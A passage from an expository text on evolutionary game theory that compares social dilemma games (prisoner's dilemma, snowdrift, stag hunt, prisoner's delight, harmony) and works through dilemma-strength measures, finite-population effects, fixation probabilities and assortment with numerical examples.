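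The mixture of cooperators and defectors with the highest total payoff may not be the best one to aim for once the cost of changing behaviour is counted. Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, studied a well-mixed population of 50 individuals playing a prisoner's dilemma, with an institution that could reward cooperators or punish defectors. In one case, where each unit of reward cost the institution about 1.4 units, total payoff minus this cost was highest when only about half the population cooperated, although stronger rewards could have produced almost full cooperation. When each unit of punishment cost a third of a unit, total payoff minus cost was highest at about 80% cooperation.

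### When the game itself evolves

These examples have fixed payoffs, but evolution may change payoffs too. In *Evolutionary path from a prisoner's dilemma to a harmony game*, Király, Varga and Garay (2026) model pairs of predators that hunt the same herd. Each predator either chases the prey openly or stalks it. Chasing is the cooperative behaviour because it demands more of the predator but disrupts the herd, which helps its partner make a kill.

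The payoffs depend on the predators' size, m. In the numerical example, a successful predator kills prey of size m³ but can eat only m, and an unsuccessful one can eat what its partner leaves. Chasing costs 0.2m and stalking costs 0.1m. The chances of making a kill are:

| | Partner chases | Partner stalks |
|---|---|---|
| **Chaser** | 40% | 20% |
| **Stalker** | 42.5% | 10% |

A chaser hunting with a stalker, for example, eats its own kill 20% of the time. Another 34% of the time (0.8 × 0.425), it fails but its partner succeeds, and it eats any leftovers. Its payoff S is the average amount it eats minus 0.2m.

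Király and colleagues assume that behaviour adapts quickly and size evolves slowly in small steps. At each size, the population therefore settles into the ESS of the current game before its size changes again. Their equations give these payoffs at four sizes:

| Size m | R | S | T | P | T − S | How often predators chase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.050 | −0.075 | 0.003 | −0.038 | 0.078 | Never |
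| 0.8 | 0.045 | −0.058 | 0.138 | −0.029 | 0.195 | Never |
| 1.2 | 0.367 | 0.180 | 0.451 | 0.048 | 0.271 | 61% of the time |
| 1.5 | 0.660 | 0.510 | 0.660 | 0.135 | 0.150 | Always |

The smallest predators are in deadlock, where two stalkers do better than two chasers. The game then changes three times as size increases:

- **At m = 0.58 (1/√3), R overtakes P.** Two chasers now earn more than two stalkers, but stalking is still the better choice against either partner. The game is a prisoner's dilemma.
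- **At m = 1, S overtakes P.** Prey become too large for one predator to finish, and leftovers make a failed chase less costly. Chasing is now the better choice when the partner stalks, which makes this a hawk–dove game, another name for the snowdrift game. Predators chase with probability 2 − 2/m², which rises from 0 to 1 during this stage.
- **At m = 1.41 (√2), T falls to the level of R.** One carcass now feeds two predators fully. Stalking beside a chaser no longer pays more than chasing, and all predators chase.

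In the last stage T stays equal to R, so the temptation disappears but does not reverse. Király and colleagues call the result a harmony game. In the stricter classification used here, it is on the border between the snowdrift game and the prisoner's delight, because a chaser still earns less than a stalker it hunts with (0.34m against 0.44m). Partner preference and T > S hold at every size. Chasing goes from absent to universal even though chasers lose to stalkers throughout. They lose by more at size 1.2, where chasing is common, than at size 0.8, where it is absent.

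Selection for larger size drives these changes. In a population of stalkers with m above 0.58, a slightly larger predator gains more from bigger prey than it loses to the extra demands of hunting. Below 0.58, it loses more than it gains, and predators evolve to be smaller. A population that starts in the prisoner's dilemma therefore evolves out of it without any selection for helping partners.

Király and colleagues chose the numbers arbitrarily and present the model as an illustration only inspired by lions. Cooperation in the model depends on prey size increasing faster than appetite, and other assumptions need not lead to a harmony game. The example shows that ordinary selection in a well-mixed population can remove a dilemma, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens.

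### Measures of dilemma strength

Some researchers describe a game by how strongly it discourages cooperation. Ito and Tanimoto (2018), in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes*, use two measures from Tanimoto's earlier work. The "gamble-intending dilemma", D_g = T − R, is greed under another name, and the "risk-averting dilemma", D_r = P − S, is fear. These two numbers fully determine the replicator equation, and the interior equilibrium becomes

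x* = D_r / (D_r − D_g).

They are less informative when players meet repeatedly or when cooperators tend to meet one another, because the advantage of mutual cooperation over mutual defection then matters as well. Wang, Kokubo and colleagues (2015), in *Universal scaling for the dilemma strength in evolutionary games*, therefore introduced scaled measures, which divide greed and fear by this advantage:

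D′_g = (T − R) / (R − P) and D′_r = (P − S) / (R − P).

In the donation game, scaled greed and scaled fear both equal c/(b − c). With a cost of 1, they are 0.5 if the benefit is 3 and 0.1 if the benefit is 11. Cooperators who meet partners at random and only once die out equally fast in both cases, but the size of the benefit matters when encounters can continue. If each round is followed by another with probability q, and cooperators stop cooperating with a partner who defects, Ito and Tanimoto's formulas reduce scaled greed to (1 − q)D′_g − q and scaled fear to (1 − q)D′_r. Greed disappears once q exceeds 1/3 if the benefit is 3, but only 1/11 if the benefit is 11. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes a stag hunt, in which cooperation can persist once it is common enough.

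The scaled measures also contain information about the mixed pair. Adding greed, fear and R − P gives T − S, so when R > P,

(T − S) / (R − P) = 1 + D′_g + D′_r.

A cooperator loses to the defector it meets if D′_g + D′_r is greater than −1. Partner preference holds if D′_g and D′_r are each greater than −1. But Ito and Tanimoto classify games only by the signs of these two measures, which puts the prisoner's delight and harmony in the same "trivial" class.

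The signs are also misleading when R is less than P. In the altered prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = 6, T = 5 and P = 7, the scaled measures are −0.5 and −0.25. Two negative values would normally indicate that cooperation wins, but here defection wins. The measures are useful only after checking that mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection.

An older measure, Anatol Rapoport's K-index, divides R − P by the defector's lead, T − S. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* mentions the index and calls R − P the "value of exchange". A higher K indicates a game more favourable to cooperation. Because T − S is the sum of greed, fear and R − P, K cannot show whether greed or fear is present. The snowdrift game and the stag hunt in the earlier table of five games both have R − P = 3 and T − S = 3, so K is 1 for both, although cooperators and defectors coexist in the snowdrift game and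 the stag hunt ends in either full cooperation or full defection.

Measuring greed and fear separately does not show how often each matters. In the vaccination model of *Evolving cognitive environment drives critical transitions in voluntary vaccination dynamics*, scaled greed influences the outcome much more than scaled fear. One reason is that people who skip vaccination and stay healthy make up roughly 40–60% of the population, while those who get vaccinated and still fall ill make up only 5–15%. Similarly, the replicator equation weights greed by x, the fraction of cooperators, and fear by 1 − x, so greed matters little while cooperators are rare.

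Arefin, Kabir and colleagues (2020), in *Social efficiency deficit deciphers social dilemmas*, measure a dilemma by its social efficiency deficit, which is the highest possible average payoff minus the average payoff at the evolutionary equilibrium. The deficit is b − c in the donation game and 33.8 − 23.6 = 10.2 points in the Hawk and Mouse contests. Unlike greed and fear, it shows when a population's average payoff at equilibrium is far below the highest possible, and it can be calculated for games with many players or strategies.

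Arefin and colleagues regard the deficit and dilemma strength as two aspects of the same thing, because a larger deficit goes with a weaker dilemma in their examples. This relationship holds if the gain from defecting stays the same while mutual cooperation becomes more rewarding. But in general, neither measure determines the other. Doubling every payoff doubles the deficit but leaves D′_g and D′_r unchanged. In the donation game, raising b and c by the same amount leaves the deficit unchanged but makes the dilemma stronger.

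Arefin and colleagues also advise policymakers to increase the deficit so that the gap between what is and what could be encourages change. In a large well-mixed population, the gap has no such effect. Raising b in the donation game adds the same amount to R and T, which widens the gap without slowing the spread of defection. Arefin and colleagues accept that such changes alone cannot overturn defection in this game and that overturning it requires a new rule, such as repeated interaction. Changing the rules of the encounter can also make the defector's lead, T − S, start to matter. *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* finds that the equilibrium shifts in proportion to this lead when competitors also play each other.

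## Small populations and competitors who play each other

In a small population, a defector's payoff lead over a cooperator it plays can affect which strategy spreads, because two individuals who compete have often played each other. In a very large mixed population, competitors have almost never played each other, so the lead has no effect on which strategy spreads.

Suppose a population of N individuals contains i cooperators, and everyone plays everyone else once. A cooperator meets i − 1 other cooperators and N − i defectors. A defector meets i cooperators and N − i − 1 other defectors. Their average payoffs are

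f_C = [(i − 1)R + (N − i)S] / (N − 1) and

f_D = [iT + (N − i − 1)P] / (N − 1).

Now compare one cooperator with one defector. They have N − 2 opponents in common, of whom i − 1 are cooperators and N − i − 1 are defectors. Against each of these opponents, their payoffs come from the same column of the payoff table. The only other encounter is the one between the two of them, in which the cooperator earns S and the defector earns T. Subtracting therefore gives

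(N − 1)(f_C − f_D) = (i − 1)(R − T) + (N − i − 1)(S − P) + (S − T).

In the payoff difference between a cooperator and a defector, greed or fear counts once for each opponent they share, and the cooperator's loss from playing the defector counts once. This loss becomes a smaller part of the total as the population grows. When N = 2, they share no opponents, so the difference is just S − T.

### Losing without temptation in a small population

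The prisoner's delight isolates the effect of the loss. With R = 4, S = 2, T = 3 and P = 1, a cooperator earns 1 more than a defector against every shared opponent and 1 less when the two play each other. The right-hand side is therefore (N − 2) − 1 = N − 3. Defectors earn more in a population of two, the types tie in a population of three, and cooperators earn more in any larger population.

The two households on the unpaved track play the same kind of game. If one household stops filling potholes while its neighbour continues, it loses 1 and its neighbour loses 2. Stopping is therefore the better choice if the neighbour is the household's only rival and all that matters is being ahead.

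In *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004) connect this effect with the biologist W. D. Hamilton's work on spite, behaviour that succeeds by lowering others' payoffs. They also credit Schaffer (1988) with observing that, in a finite population, the strategy with the highest absolute payoff need not have the highest relative payoff.

How small the population must be for defectors to earn more depends on how far a defector leads the cooperator it meets. One of Taylor and colleagues' examples is a prisoner's delight with R = 3.1, T = 3, S = 1.02 and P = 1. Cooperating earns 0.1 more than defecting against a cooperator and 0.02 more against a defector, but a defector earns 1.98 more than the cooperator it meets. Defectors earn more than cooperators in every mixed population of up to 21 individuals. Cooperators earn more in every mixed population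 only when there are at least 102 individuals. Between these sizes, a single mutant of either type earns less than the residents.

In the donation game, the identity becomes

f_C − f_D = −c − b/(N − 1).

The benefit b now works against cooperators, because part of it goes to a rival. With b = 3 and c = 1, defectors are ahead by 4 when N = 2, by 2 when N = 4 and by 1.1 when N = 31.

Adding a constant to a column of the payoff table can now change which type earns more. In a population of two, defectors earn more than cooperators in the prisoner's delight above, but cooperators earn more if S and P each rise by 1.5.

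### When one partner is also the rival

Population size matters in these examples because it determines how much of an individual's payoff comes from playing its rival. In *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games*, Christoph Hauert and Jacek Miękisz separate population size from this share of the payoff by studying an infinite population in which each individual has only k partners.

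Evolution in their model proceeds by comparing pairs. Two random individuals compare their average payoffs, and one may adopt the other's strategy, with a probability that rises linearly with the other's advantage. In the usual version, all k partners of each individual are random members of the population, and the result is the replicator equation whatever the value of k. In the modified version, the two competitors play each other and each has k − 1 random partners besides. If x is the share of cooperators, a competing cooperator and defector then differ by

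k(f_C − f_D) = (k − 1)[x(R − T) + (1 − x)(S − P)] + (S − T).

This has the same form as the identity for a finite population, with k in place of N − 1. A population of millions can therefore behave like a population of five if everyone has four partners and competes with one of them. With k = 1, the outcome of every game depends only on S and T, and the type that earns more in a mixed pair takes over.

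With two or more partners, the mixture at which both types earn the same moves from x* to

x*_k = x* + (T − S) / [(k − 1)(R − S − T + P)].

The expression R − S − T + P is negative in the snowdrift game and positive in the stag hunt. A defector's advantage over the cooperator it plays (T > S) therefore lowers the share of cooperators in the snowdrift game and raises the threshold in the stag hunt.

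The prisoner's dilemma has no such mixture, and only the speed of the cooperators' decline changes. In the donation game, the defectors' advantage rises from c to c + b/k. With b = 3, c = 1 and k = 4, the advantage is 1.75 instead of 1, so cooperators fall from 95% to 5% of the population in 3.4 units of time instead of 5.9.

For the snowdrift game, Hauert and Miękisz use the standard version with a benefit b and a shared cost c. They describe it by a single ratio, r = c/(2b − c), which is the cost divided by the net benefit when both cooperate. The usual equilibrium is 1 − r. If competitors play each other, it falls to

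x*_k = 1 − r(k + 1)/(k − 1).

With k = 4 and r = 0.3, the share of cooperators falls from 70% to 50%. The payoffs b = 13 and c = 6 give r = 0.3, with R = 10, S = 7, T = 13 and P = 0. At 70% cooperators, both types average 9.1 against random partners. Over three random encounters and one with each other, the cooperator totals 27.3 + 7 = 34.3 and the defector 27.3 + 13 = 40.3, so cooperators decline. At 50%, cooperators average 8.5 against random partners and defectors 6.5. The cooperator gains 2 more than the defector in each of the three random encounters and 6 less when they play each other, so both total 32.5.

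Cooperators disappear when r exceeds (k − 1)/(k + 1), which is 3/5 for k = 4, where c is three quarters of b. A rare cooperator has four defecting partners and earns b − c from each. The defector competing with it earns b from their encounter and nothing from its other three partners, who also defect. The cooperator falls behind when 4(b − c) is less than b. Hauert and Miękisz simulated a population of 10,000, and the results closely matched both equilibrium formulas.

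In the stag hunt with a stag worth 10 to each hunter and a hare worth 3, the threshold share of stag hunters rises from 30% to 40% when k = 4. If the hare is worth 7.5 or more, no share is enough, and everyone ends up hunting hares. With random partners, stag hunting could still persist if the initial share of stag hunters were high enough.

The formula shows that playing competitors favours defectors in every game with T > S, including the prisoner's delight. With the payoffs used earlier, defectors take over if k = 1, neither type has an advantage if k = 2, and cooperators take over if k is larger. Harmony is the exception among the five games, because cooperators win mixed pairs and so benefit from playing competitors.

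Hauert and Miękisz also study a finite version of their model, in which individuals almost always adopt the better-paid strategy, with rare errors and mutations. A state is stochastically stable if the population still spends a positive share of its time there as errors become vanishingly rare. In the snowdrift game with competitors who play each other, universal defection is the stochastically stable state when r exceeds the same threshold of 3/5. In the stag hunt with k = 4, only universal cooperation is stable if a hare is worth less than a quarter of a stag, only universal defection is stable if it is worth more than half, and both are stable in between. These stag-hunt thresholds are formally the same when the rival comes from the whole population, but in simulations of that case with 100 individuals, cooperation prevailed until a hare was worth about half a stag. Hauert and Miękisz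 attribute the difference to matching coincidences that are possible but very unlikely, and they doubt that the limit of vanishing errors is a good guide for modelling.

### Chance and takeover

In a small population, the less successful strategy can take over through chance births and deaths. The standard model is the Moran process. At each step, one individual, chosen with probability proportional to its fitness, reproduces. The offspring inherits its parent's strategy and replaces a random member of the population, so the population size N stays constant.

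Fitness combines a fixed background value with the payoff from the game:

fitness = 1 − β + β × payoff.

The number β is the intensity of selection. At β = 0, the game has no effect on reproduction. Under weak selection, β is close to zero, and payoffs change an individual's chances of reproducing only slightly. In the replicator equation, β only sets the speed of change, but in a finite population it determines how often the strategy with the higher payoff loses by chance.

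Without mutation, the population eventually consists of a single type. The fixation probability of cooperation, ρ_C, is the chance that a single cooperator among N − 1 defectors becomes the ancestor of the whole population. ρ_D is the same probability for a single defector among N − 1 cooperators. If β = 0, both are 1/N, because every individual is equally likely to become the common ancestor. Selection helps a mutant if its fixation probability exceeds this neutral value.

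Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, derive the general formula step by step. When there are i cooperators, let γ_i be a defector's fitness divided by a cooperator's. This ratio is also the chance that the next change removes a cooperator, divided by the chance that it adds one. Then

ρ_C = 1 / (1 + γ_1 + γ_1γ_2 + … + γ_1γ_2⋯γ_(N−1)) and

ρ_D / ρ_C = γ_1γ_2⋯γ_(N−1).

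For two players in the prisoner's delight with S = 2, T = 3 and β = 0.1, the cooperator's fitness is 1.1 and the defector's is 1.2. The cooperator takes over with probability 1.1/2.3, or 48%, and the defector with probability 52%.

### When a cooperator beats chance

Under weak selection, γ_i is approximately 1 − β(f_C − f_D), where f_C and f_D are the payoffs when there are i cooperators. In the formula for ρ_C, the ratio γ_1 appears in N − 1 of the products, γ_2 in N − 2, and γ_(N−1) in only one. Payoffs while cooperators are rare therefore matter most to a lone cooperator's chance of fixation, because its descendants must survive that stage first.

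Adding up the payoff differences with these weights shows that ρ_C exceeds 1/N when

(N − 2)[(R − T) + 2(S − P)] > 3(T − S).

Rearranging gives the form published by Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*:

(N − 2)R + (2N − 1)S > (N + 1)T + (2N − 4)P.

For N = 2 this reduces to S > T. For large N it becomes R + 2S > T + 2P, which means that cooperators would earn more than defectors in a population with one third cooperators. *Finite populations with frequency-dependent selection* (2012) states the result this way. In a stag hunt, the condition holds when the threshold x* is below 1/3, so the result is called the one-third law. Traulsen and Hauert explain the fraction by averaging over a whole invasion, during which an invader has about one third of its encounters with its own type and the rest with the other.

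With a stag worth 10 and a hare worth 3, x* is 0.3, just low enough. The exact condition is N − 2 > 9, so in populations of 12 or more, a lone stag hunter's descendants are more likely to take over than they would be by chance alone. They sometimes pass the threshold by luck, and selection then completes the takeover often enough to outweigh the earlier losses.

Nowak and colleagues applied the condition to repeated prisoner's dilemmas with R = 3, T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0. The two strategies were tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move, and always defecting. Tit-for-tat loses to a defector only in the first round, so the payoff gap in a mixed pair is 5 however long the game lasts. The advantage of two tit-for-tat players over two defectors grows by 2 every round. A single tit-for-tat player is more likely than chance to take over the population if games last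 more than 10.5 rounds on average in a population of three, 6.75 in a population of four, and 3 in a very large one.

For a fixed intensity of selection, however, Nowak and colleagues found that tit-for-tat does best in populations of intermediate size. In very small populations, a tit-for-tat player helps its competitors too much. In very large ones, selection against rare tit-for-tat players is too consistent for them to spread by chance.

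The one-third law holds when β is small compared with 1/N. If βN is large, Traulsen and Hauert recover the prediction of the replicator equation, and a strategy at a disadvantage when rare almost never takes over. Within its range the law is robust. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) lists derivations for several processes besides Moran's, including the Wright–Fisher process, in which the whole population is replaced at once, but it also discusses exceptions.

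Nowak and colleagues also use fixation probabilities to redefine evolutionary stability for a population of size N. A resident strategy is stable if a single mutant earns less than the residents and has less than a 1/N chance of taking over. When N = 2, defection meets both requirements if and only if T > S. In the prisoner's delight, a population of two defectors is therefore stable against a cooperating mutant, although only cooperation is stable under the usual ESS definition.

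### When cooperation beats defection

A lone cooperator may be more likely to take over a population than a neutral mutant would be, while a lone defector is more likely still. If mutations are rare and equally common in both directions, the population usually consists of all cooperators or all defectors, and it switches only when a mutant takes over. It spends more time cooperating than defecting when ρ_C, a lone cooperator's chance of taking over, exceeds ρ_D, a lone defector's chance. *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014) therefore separates the comparison with the neutral value from the comparison with the other strategy.

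In the formula for ρ_D/ρ_C, each γ_i appears once, so every composition of the population has the same weight. Adding the payoff differences without any extra weight for rare cooperators gives

(N − 2)[(R − T) + (S − P)] > 2(T − S),

or, after rearranging,

(N − 2)(R − P) > N(T − S).

The condition now compares the defector's lead, T − S, with the advantage of mutual cooperation over mutual defection, R − P. If T > S, Rapoport's K-index, (R − P)/(T − S), must exceed N/(N − 2). The index is the right measure here because greed and fear have equal weight.

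Applying both conditions to the five games with R = 4 and P = 1 gives these results under weak selection:

| Game | T | S | A lone cooperator beats chance | Cooperation is favoured over defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 0 | Never | Never |
| Snowdrift | 5 | 2 | If N is 12 or more | Never |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 0 | Never | Never |
| Prisoner's delight | 3 | 2 | If N is 4 or more | If N is 4 or more |
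| Harmony | 2 | 3 | Always | Always |

In the snowdrift game, each type does well when rare, so in a large enough population a lone mutant of either type is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant, whose probability is 1/N. Defectors still have the higher fixation probability. In a stag hunt, each type does badly when rare, and a lone cooperator can be more likely to take over than a lone defector but less likely than a neutral mutant. With a stag worth 10 and a hare worth 3, cooperators have the higher fixation probability from N = 4, but it exceeds 1/N only from N = 12. In a population of 10 with β = 0.01, for example, a lone stag hunter takes over with probability 9.96% and a lone hare hunter with probability 8.80%. Both are below the neutral 10%, so selection works against replacing either convention, but more strongly against replacing stag hunting.

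In large populations, Traulsen and Hauert's general results for such games depend only on the threshold x*:

- Below 1/3, a lone cooperator beats chance and a lone defector does not.
- Between 1/3 and 1/2, neither beats chance, but cooperation is favoured over defection.
- Between 1/2 and 2/3, neither beats chance, and defection is favoured.
- Above 2/3, a lone defector beats chance and a lone cooperator does not.

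Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, prove that the same inequality determines which strategy is more common on average for any mutation rate and any intensity of selection, not only when mutation is rare and selection is weak. The result requires that payoffs from different encounters add up and that evolution depends only on the difference between the two types' payoffs. The proof uses a symmetry. When the two sides of the inequality are equal, the cooperators' advantage with i cooperators equals the defectors' advantage with i defectors. Swapping the two types then changes nothing, so both must be equally common on average.

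One of their examples is a snowdrift game with R = 10, S = 3, T = 11 and P = 1. Here R − P is 9 and T − S is 8, so cooperators are more common when 9(N − 2) > 8N, which means when the population N is above 18. With the same payoffs, defectors are more common in populations below 18, and the two are equally common at 18.

Antal and colleagues trace this dependence on N to the usual assumption that individuals do not play themselves. If they did, a cooperator would earn R from itself and S from a defector, while the defector would earn T from the cooperator and P from itself. The comparison of S with T would be replaced by comparisons within each column of the payoff matrix, R with T and S with P, and the condition would be R + S > T + P at every population size. Dividing the actual condition by N gives (1 − 2/N)(R − P) > T − S. The factor 1 − 2/N is an instance of what Nowak, Tarnita and Antal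 (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, call the structure coefficient, σ.

The standard Moran process meets Antal and colleagues' requirements only under weak selection, because reproduction in it depends on the ratio of fitnesses rather than the difference. Taylor and colleagues give an example with R = 1.9, S = 1.1, T = 2 and P = 1, where fitness equals total payoff. R − P and T − S are both 0.9, so defectors should be favoured at every N according to the inequality. Yet from about 650 individuals upwards, a lone cooperator has a better chance of taking over the population than a neutral mutant would, and a lone defector does not. The cooperators' lead of 0.1 when they are rare is a 10% advantage because payoffs are then around 1, while the defectors' lead of 0.1 when cooperators are common is only 5% because payoffs are then around 2.

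In another of Taylor and colleagues' examples, there is no temptation to defect. With R = T = 3 and S = P = 1, a player gets the same payoff against a given partner whether it cooperates or defects, so the replicator equation predicts no change. But when a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator still scores 2 less. Taylor and colleagues calculate that in a population of size N, a lone cooperator takes over with probability 1/(2N) and a lone defector with probability 3/(2N).

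By their own formulas, the defector is three times as likely to take over whatever the value of N, so their conclusion that spite is decisive in small populations and irrelevant in large ones needs qualifying. The payoff gap at each step shrinks in proportion to 1/(N − 1), but a mutant's descendants have to gain N − 1 places to take over, so the total effect stays the same. The loss is unimportant in most large populations because the effects of greed and fear, if present, grow with N. When greed and fear are absent or cancel out, the loss can still decide which strategy is more likely to win.

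### When chance outweighs selection

A fixation probability does not show how long a takeover lasts, so Cremer and colleagues measured the average time until one type disappears from a population that starts with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. They used a version of the Moran process with a background fitness of 1 and much smaller payoffs, and compared mathematical approximations with simulations.

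In the donation game, they found a sharp boundary at cN ≈ 2.5, which they call the edge of neutral evolution. Below it, chance dominates, and the time to extinction grows in proportion to N. Above it, selection dominates, and the time grows only with the logarithm of N, because cooperators decline at a roughly constant percentage rate. A cost of 0.01 therefore matters little in a population well below 250, as does a cost of 0.001 in one well below 2,500.

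Their formula for the probability that cooperators eventually take over when they and defectors start in equal numbers simplifies to 1/(1 + e^(cN/2)). In a population of 1,000, the probability is 38% for a cost of 0.001 and practically zero for a cost of 0.1, compared with 50% under pure chance. At the boundary it is 22%, so selection clearly influences who wins before it dominates the time to extinction.

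For other games, the time until one type disappears follows one of four patterns:

| Situation | Growth of extinction time with N |
|---|---|
| Greed and fear both very weak | Proportional to N |
| Snowdrift game close to the border with the prisoner's dilemma or by-product mutualism | Proportional to √N |
| Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or by-product mutualism with stronger selection | Logarithmic |
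| Snowdrift game with stronger selection | Exponential |

The time is proportional to N roughly when |T − R| + |S − P| < 5/N, so doubling the population halves the payoff differences that chance can outweigh. In the snowdrift game, the time grows exponentially with N, so cooperators and defectors coexist for an extremely long time in large populations. Traulsen and Hauert therefore consider fixation probabilities to be of limited interest for such games.

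Cremer and colleagues' equations include greed and fear but leave out the encounter between competitors. Their assumptions make this omission reasonable. In the donation game, the defectors' full advantage is c + b/(N − 1), and multiplying it by N gives approximately cN + b. Since b is small compared with a background fitness of 1, it barely shifts a boundary at 2.5. The defector's lead can matter in such a population only if a single encounter noticeably changes an individual's chance of reproducing.

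Cremer and colleagues argue that chance helps to resolve social dilemmas because cooperators sometimes take over, and survive longer when they don't. Both effects are real, but they depend on starting with a population that is already half cooperators. In the donation game, a lone cooperator in a population of N always has a probability below 1/N of taking over, so chance does more to preserve cooperation that is already common than to establish it.

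## Non-random meetings and the choice of partners

Relatives often live near one another, and people choose their friends. Individuals may therefore meet their own type more often than they would by chance, which biologists call assortment. Assortment leaves the four payoffs unchanged but alters how often each type receives them. Partner preference then affects the competition between the two types, which it does not do when partners are random.

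A simple model uses a single number, r. With probability r an individual meets its own type, and otherwise it meets a random member of a large population. Iyer and Killingback (2020), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Assortative Interactions*, take this model from the biologist Alan Grafen and apply it to several games. If a share x of the population cooperates, the average payoffs are

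f_C = rR + (1 − r)[xR + (1 − x)S] and

f_D = rP + (1 − r)[xT + (1 − x)P],

so the cooperators' advantage is

f_C − f_D = r(R − P) + (1 − r)[x(R − T) + (1 − x)(S − P)].

The expression in square brackets is the advantage under random meetings. At r = 1, cooperators meet only cooperators and defectors meet only defectors, so the advantage is R − P.

As r increases, the cooperators' advantage changes at the rate

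(1 − x)(R − S) + x(T − P).

Assortment sometimes replaces a random partner with one of the player's own type. If the player is a cooperator, the random partner would have been a defector with probability 1 − x, in which case the player gains R − S. If the player is a defector, the random partner would have been a cooperator with probability x, in which case the player loses T − P. Partner preference makes both differences positive, so assortment helps cooperators relative to defectors, however common each type is.

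Without partner preference, assortment can hurt cooperators. Take the prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, and add 6 to S and P, so that anyone who meets a defector gets 6 more. This makes no difference under random meetings, but under assortment it lowers the cooperators' advantage by 6r, because defectors meet defectors more often than cooperators do. More assortment then speeds up the cooperators' decline. In the game between metric and imperial users, with R = 4, S = 2, T = 1 and P = 3, the advantage changes with r at a rate of 2 − 4x. Assortment helps whichever system is in the minority, since users of each system do best with their own kind.

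### How much assortment cooperation needs

When cooperators are rare, they earn rR + (1 − r)S on average and the defectors around them earn P. Cooperators therefore increase if

r > (P − S)/(R − S).

When defectors are rare, they earn rP + (1 − r)T and the cooperators around them earn R. Cooperation resists them if

r > (T − R)/(T − P).

The minimum assortment that rare cooperators need to spread depends on fear, and the minimum that an established population of cooperators needs to resist defectors depends on greed. The table gives both thresholds for games used earlier.

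| Game | R, S, T, P | Rare cooperators increase if r exceeds | Full cooperation is stable if r exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game (b = 3, c = 1) | 2, −1, 3, 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 0, 5, 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a higher P | 4, 0, 5, 3 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Snowdrift | 3, 2, 4, 0 | No assortment needed | 1/4 |
| Stag hunt | 10, 0, 3, 3 | 3/10 | No assortment needed |

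In the donation game, the winning strategy changes at a single value of r. In the second game, cooperators and defectors coexist when r is between 1/3 and 1/2. At r = 0.4, for example, a third of the population cooperates. In the third game, full cooperation and full defection are both stable when r is between 1/2 and 3/4, so the outcome depends on the initial share of cooperators.

For the standard snowdrift game with a shared cost, Iyer and Killingback find that cooperation takes over completely when the assortment r exceeds c/(2b), half of what the donation game requires for the same cost and benefit. In the stag hunt, stag hunters benefit equally from meeting their own type whether they do so because they are common or because of assortment. With r = 0.2, the threshold share of stag hunters falls from 30% to 12.5%.

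*Social niche construction and evolutionary transitions in individuality* describes assortment as a change of game. A population with assortment r evolves as if its members met at random and played a game in which S is higher by r(R − S) and T is lower by r(T − P). The prisoner's dilemma with R = 3 and P = 1 passes through four of the five named games in this way:

| r | Effective S | Effective T | Effective game | Outcome |
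|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | Prisoner's dilemma | Defection wins |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.4 | Snowdrift | One third cooperate |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.6 | Prisoner's delight | Cooperation wins |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 | Harmony | Cooperation wins |

The effective T falls below the effective S at r = 5/7. This does not change the outcome, because cooperators already take over from r = 1/2 onwards.

The actual lead, T − S, is useful for comparing the two types when they are equally common. Cooperators then earn more if

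(1 + r)(R − P) > (1 − r)(T − S).

The ratio (1 + r)/(1 − r) plays the same role here as the structure coefficient σ. It equals 1 when meetings are random and 3 when r = 1/2, so assortment gives more weight to the advantage of mutual cooperation and less to the defector's lead.

In the donation game, the threshold is r > c/b, or rb > c, which has the same form as Hamilton's rule for altruism between relatives. In Hamilton's rule, r is relatedness, which *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* defines as the probability that a gene variant in the cooperator and its counterpart in the recipient are identical by descent. Ale, Brown and Sullivan (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation*, stress that relatedness is only one source of assortment and that the calculation works for any other. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* describes a dispute between authors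 who consider the rule completely general and others who think it is almost always wrong. One difficulty appears in the two prisoner's dilemmas in the table of thresholds, where the assortment that cooperators need depends on how common they are, so no fixed ratio of cost to benefit is correct at every frequency. *Inclusive Fitness and Game Theory* extends the rule to such games by allowing costs and benefits to vary with the frequency of each type.

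Assortment and reciprocity together can allow cooperation to invade when neither is enough alone. Ale and colleagues assume that a player recognises its partner's strategy with probability w, and that tit-for-tat players refuse to help known defectors. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, rare tit-for-tat players cannot invade a population of defectors without assortment, however often they recognise defectors. With assortment r = 0.2, unconditional cooperators cannot invade, but tit-for-tat players can if w is above one half.

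### Searching for a partner

With a fixed r, even a lone cooperator meets other cooperators with probability r. This is reasonable for a mutant whose offspring stay close to home, but no amount of searching can find a cooperator if there are no others. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Hauert (2025), in *Positive and negative selective assortment*, model the search itself. Each player looks at k random individuals and picks one of its own type if there is one. A player's payoff comes only from encounters that it initiates, so

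f_C = R − (1 − x)^k (R − S) and

f_D = P + x^k (T − P).

In the prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, looking at two candidates is enough to sustain some cooperation. Cooperators die out if they start below 23% of the population, but from any higher share they settle at 63%. With ten candidates, the threshold falls to 4% and the stable share rises to 93%. Full cooperation is never stable, because a lone defector meets only cooperators and earns T from each.

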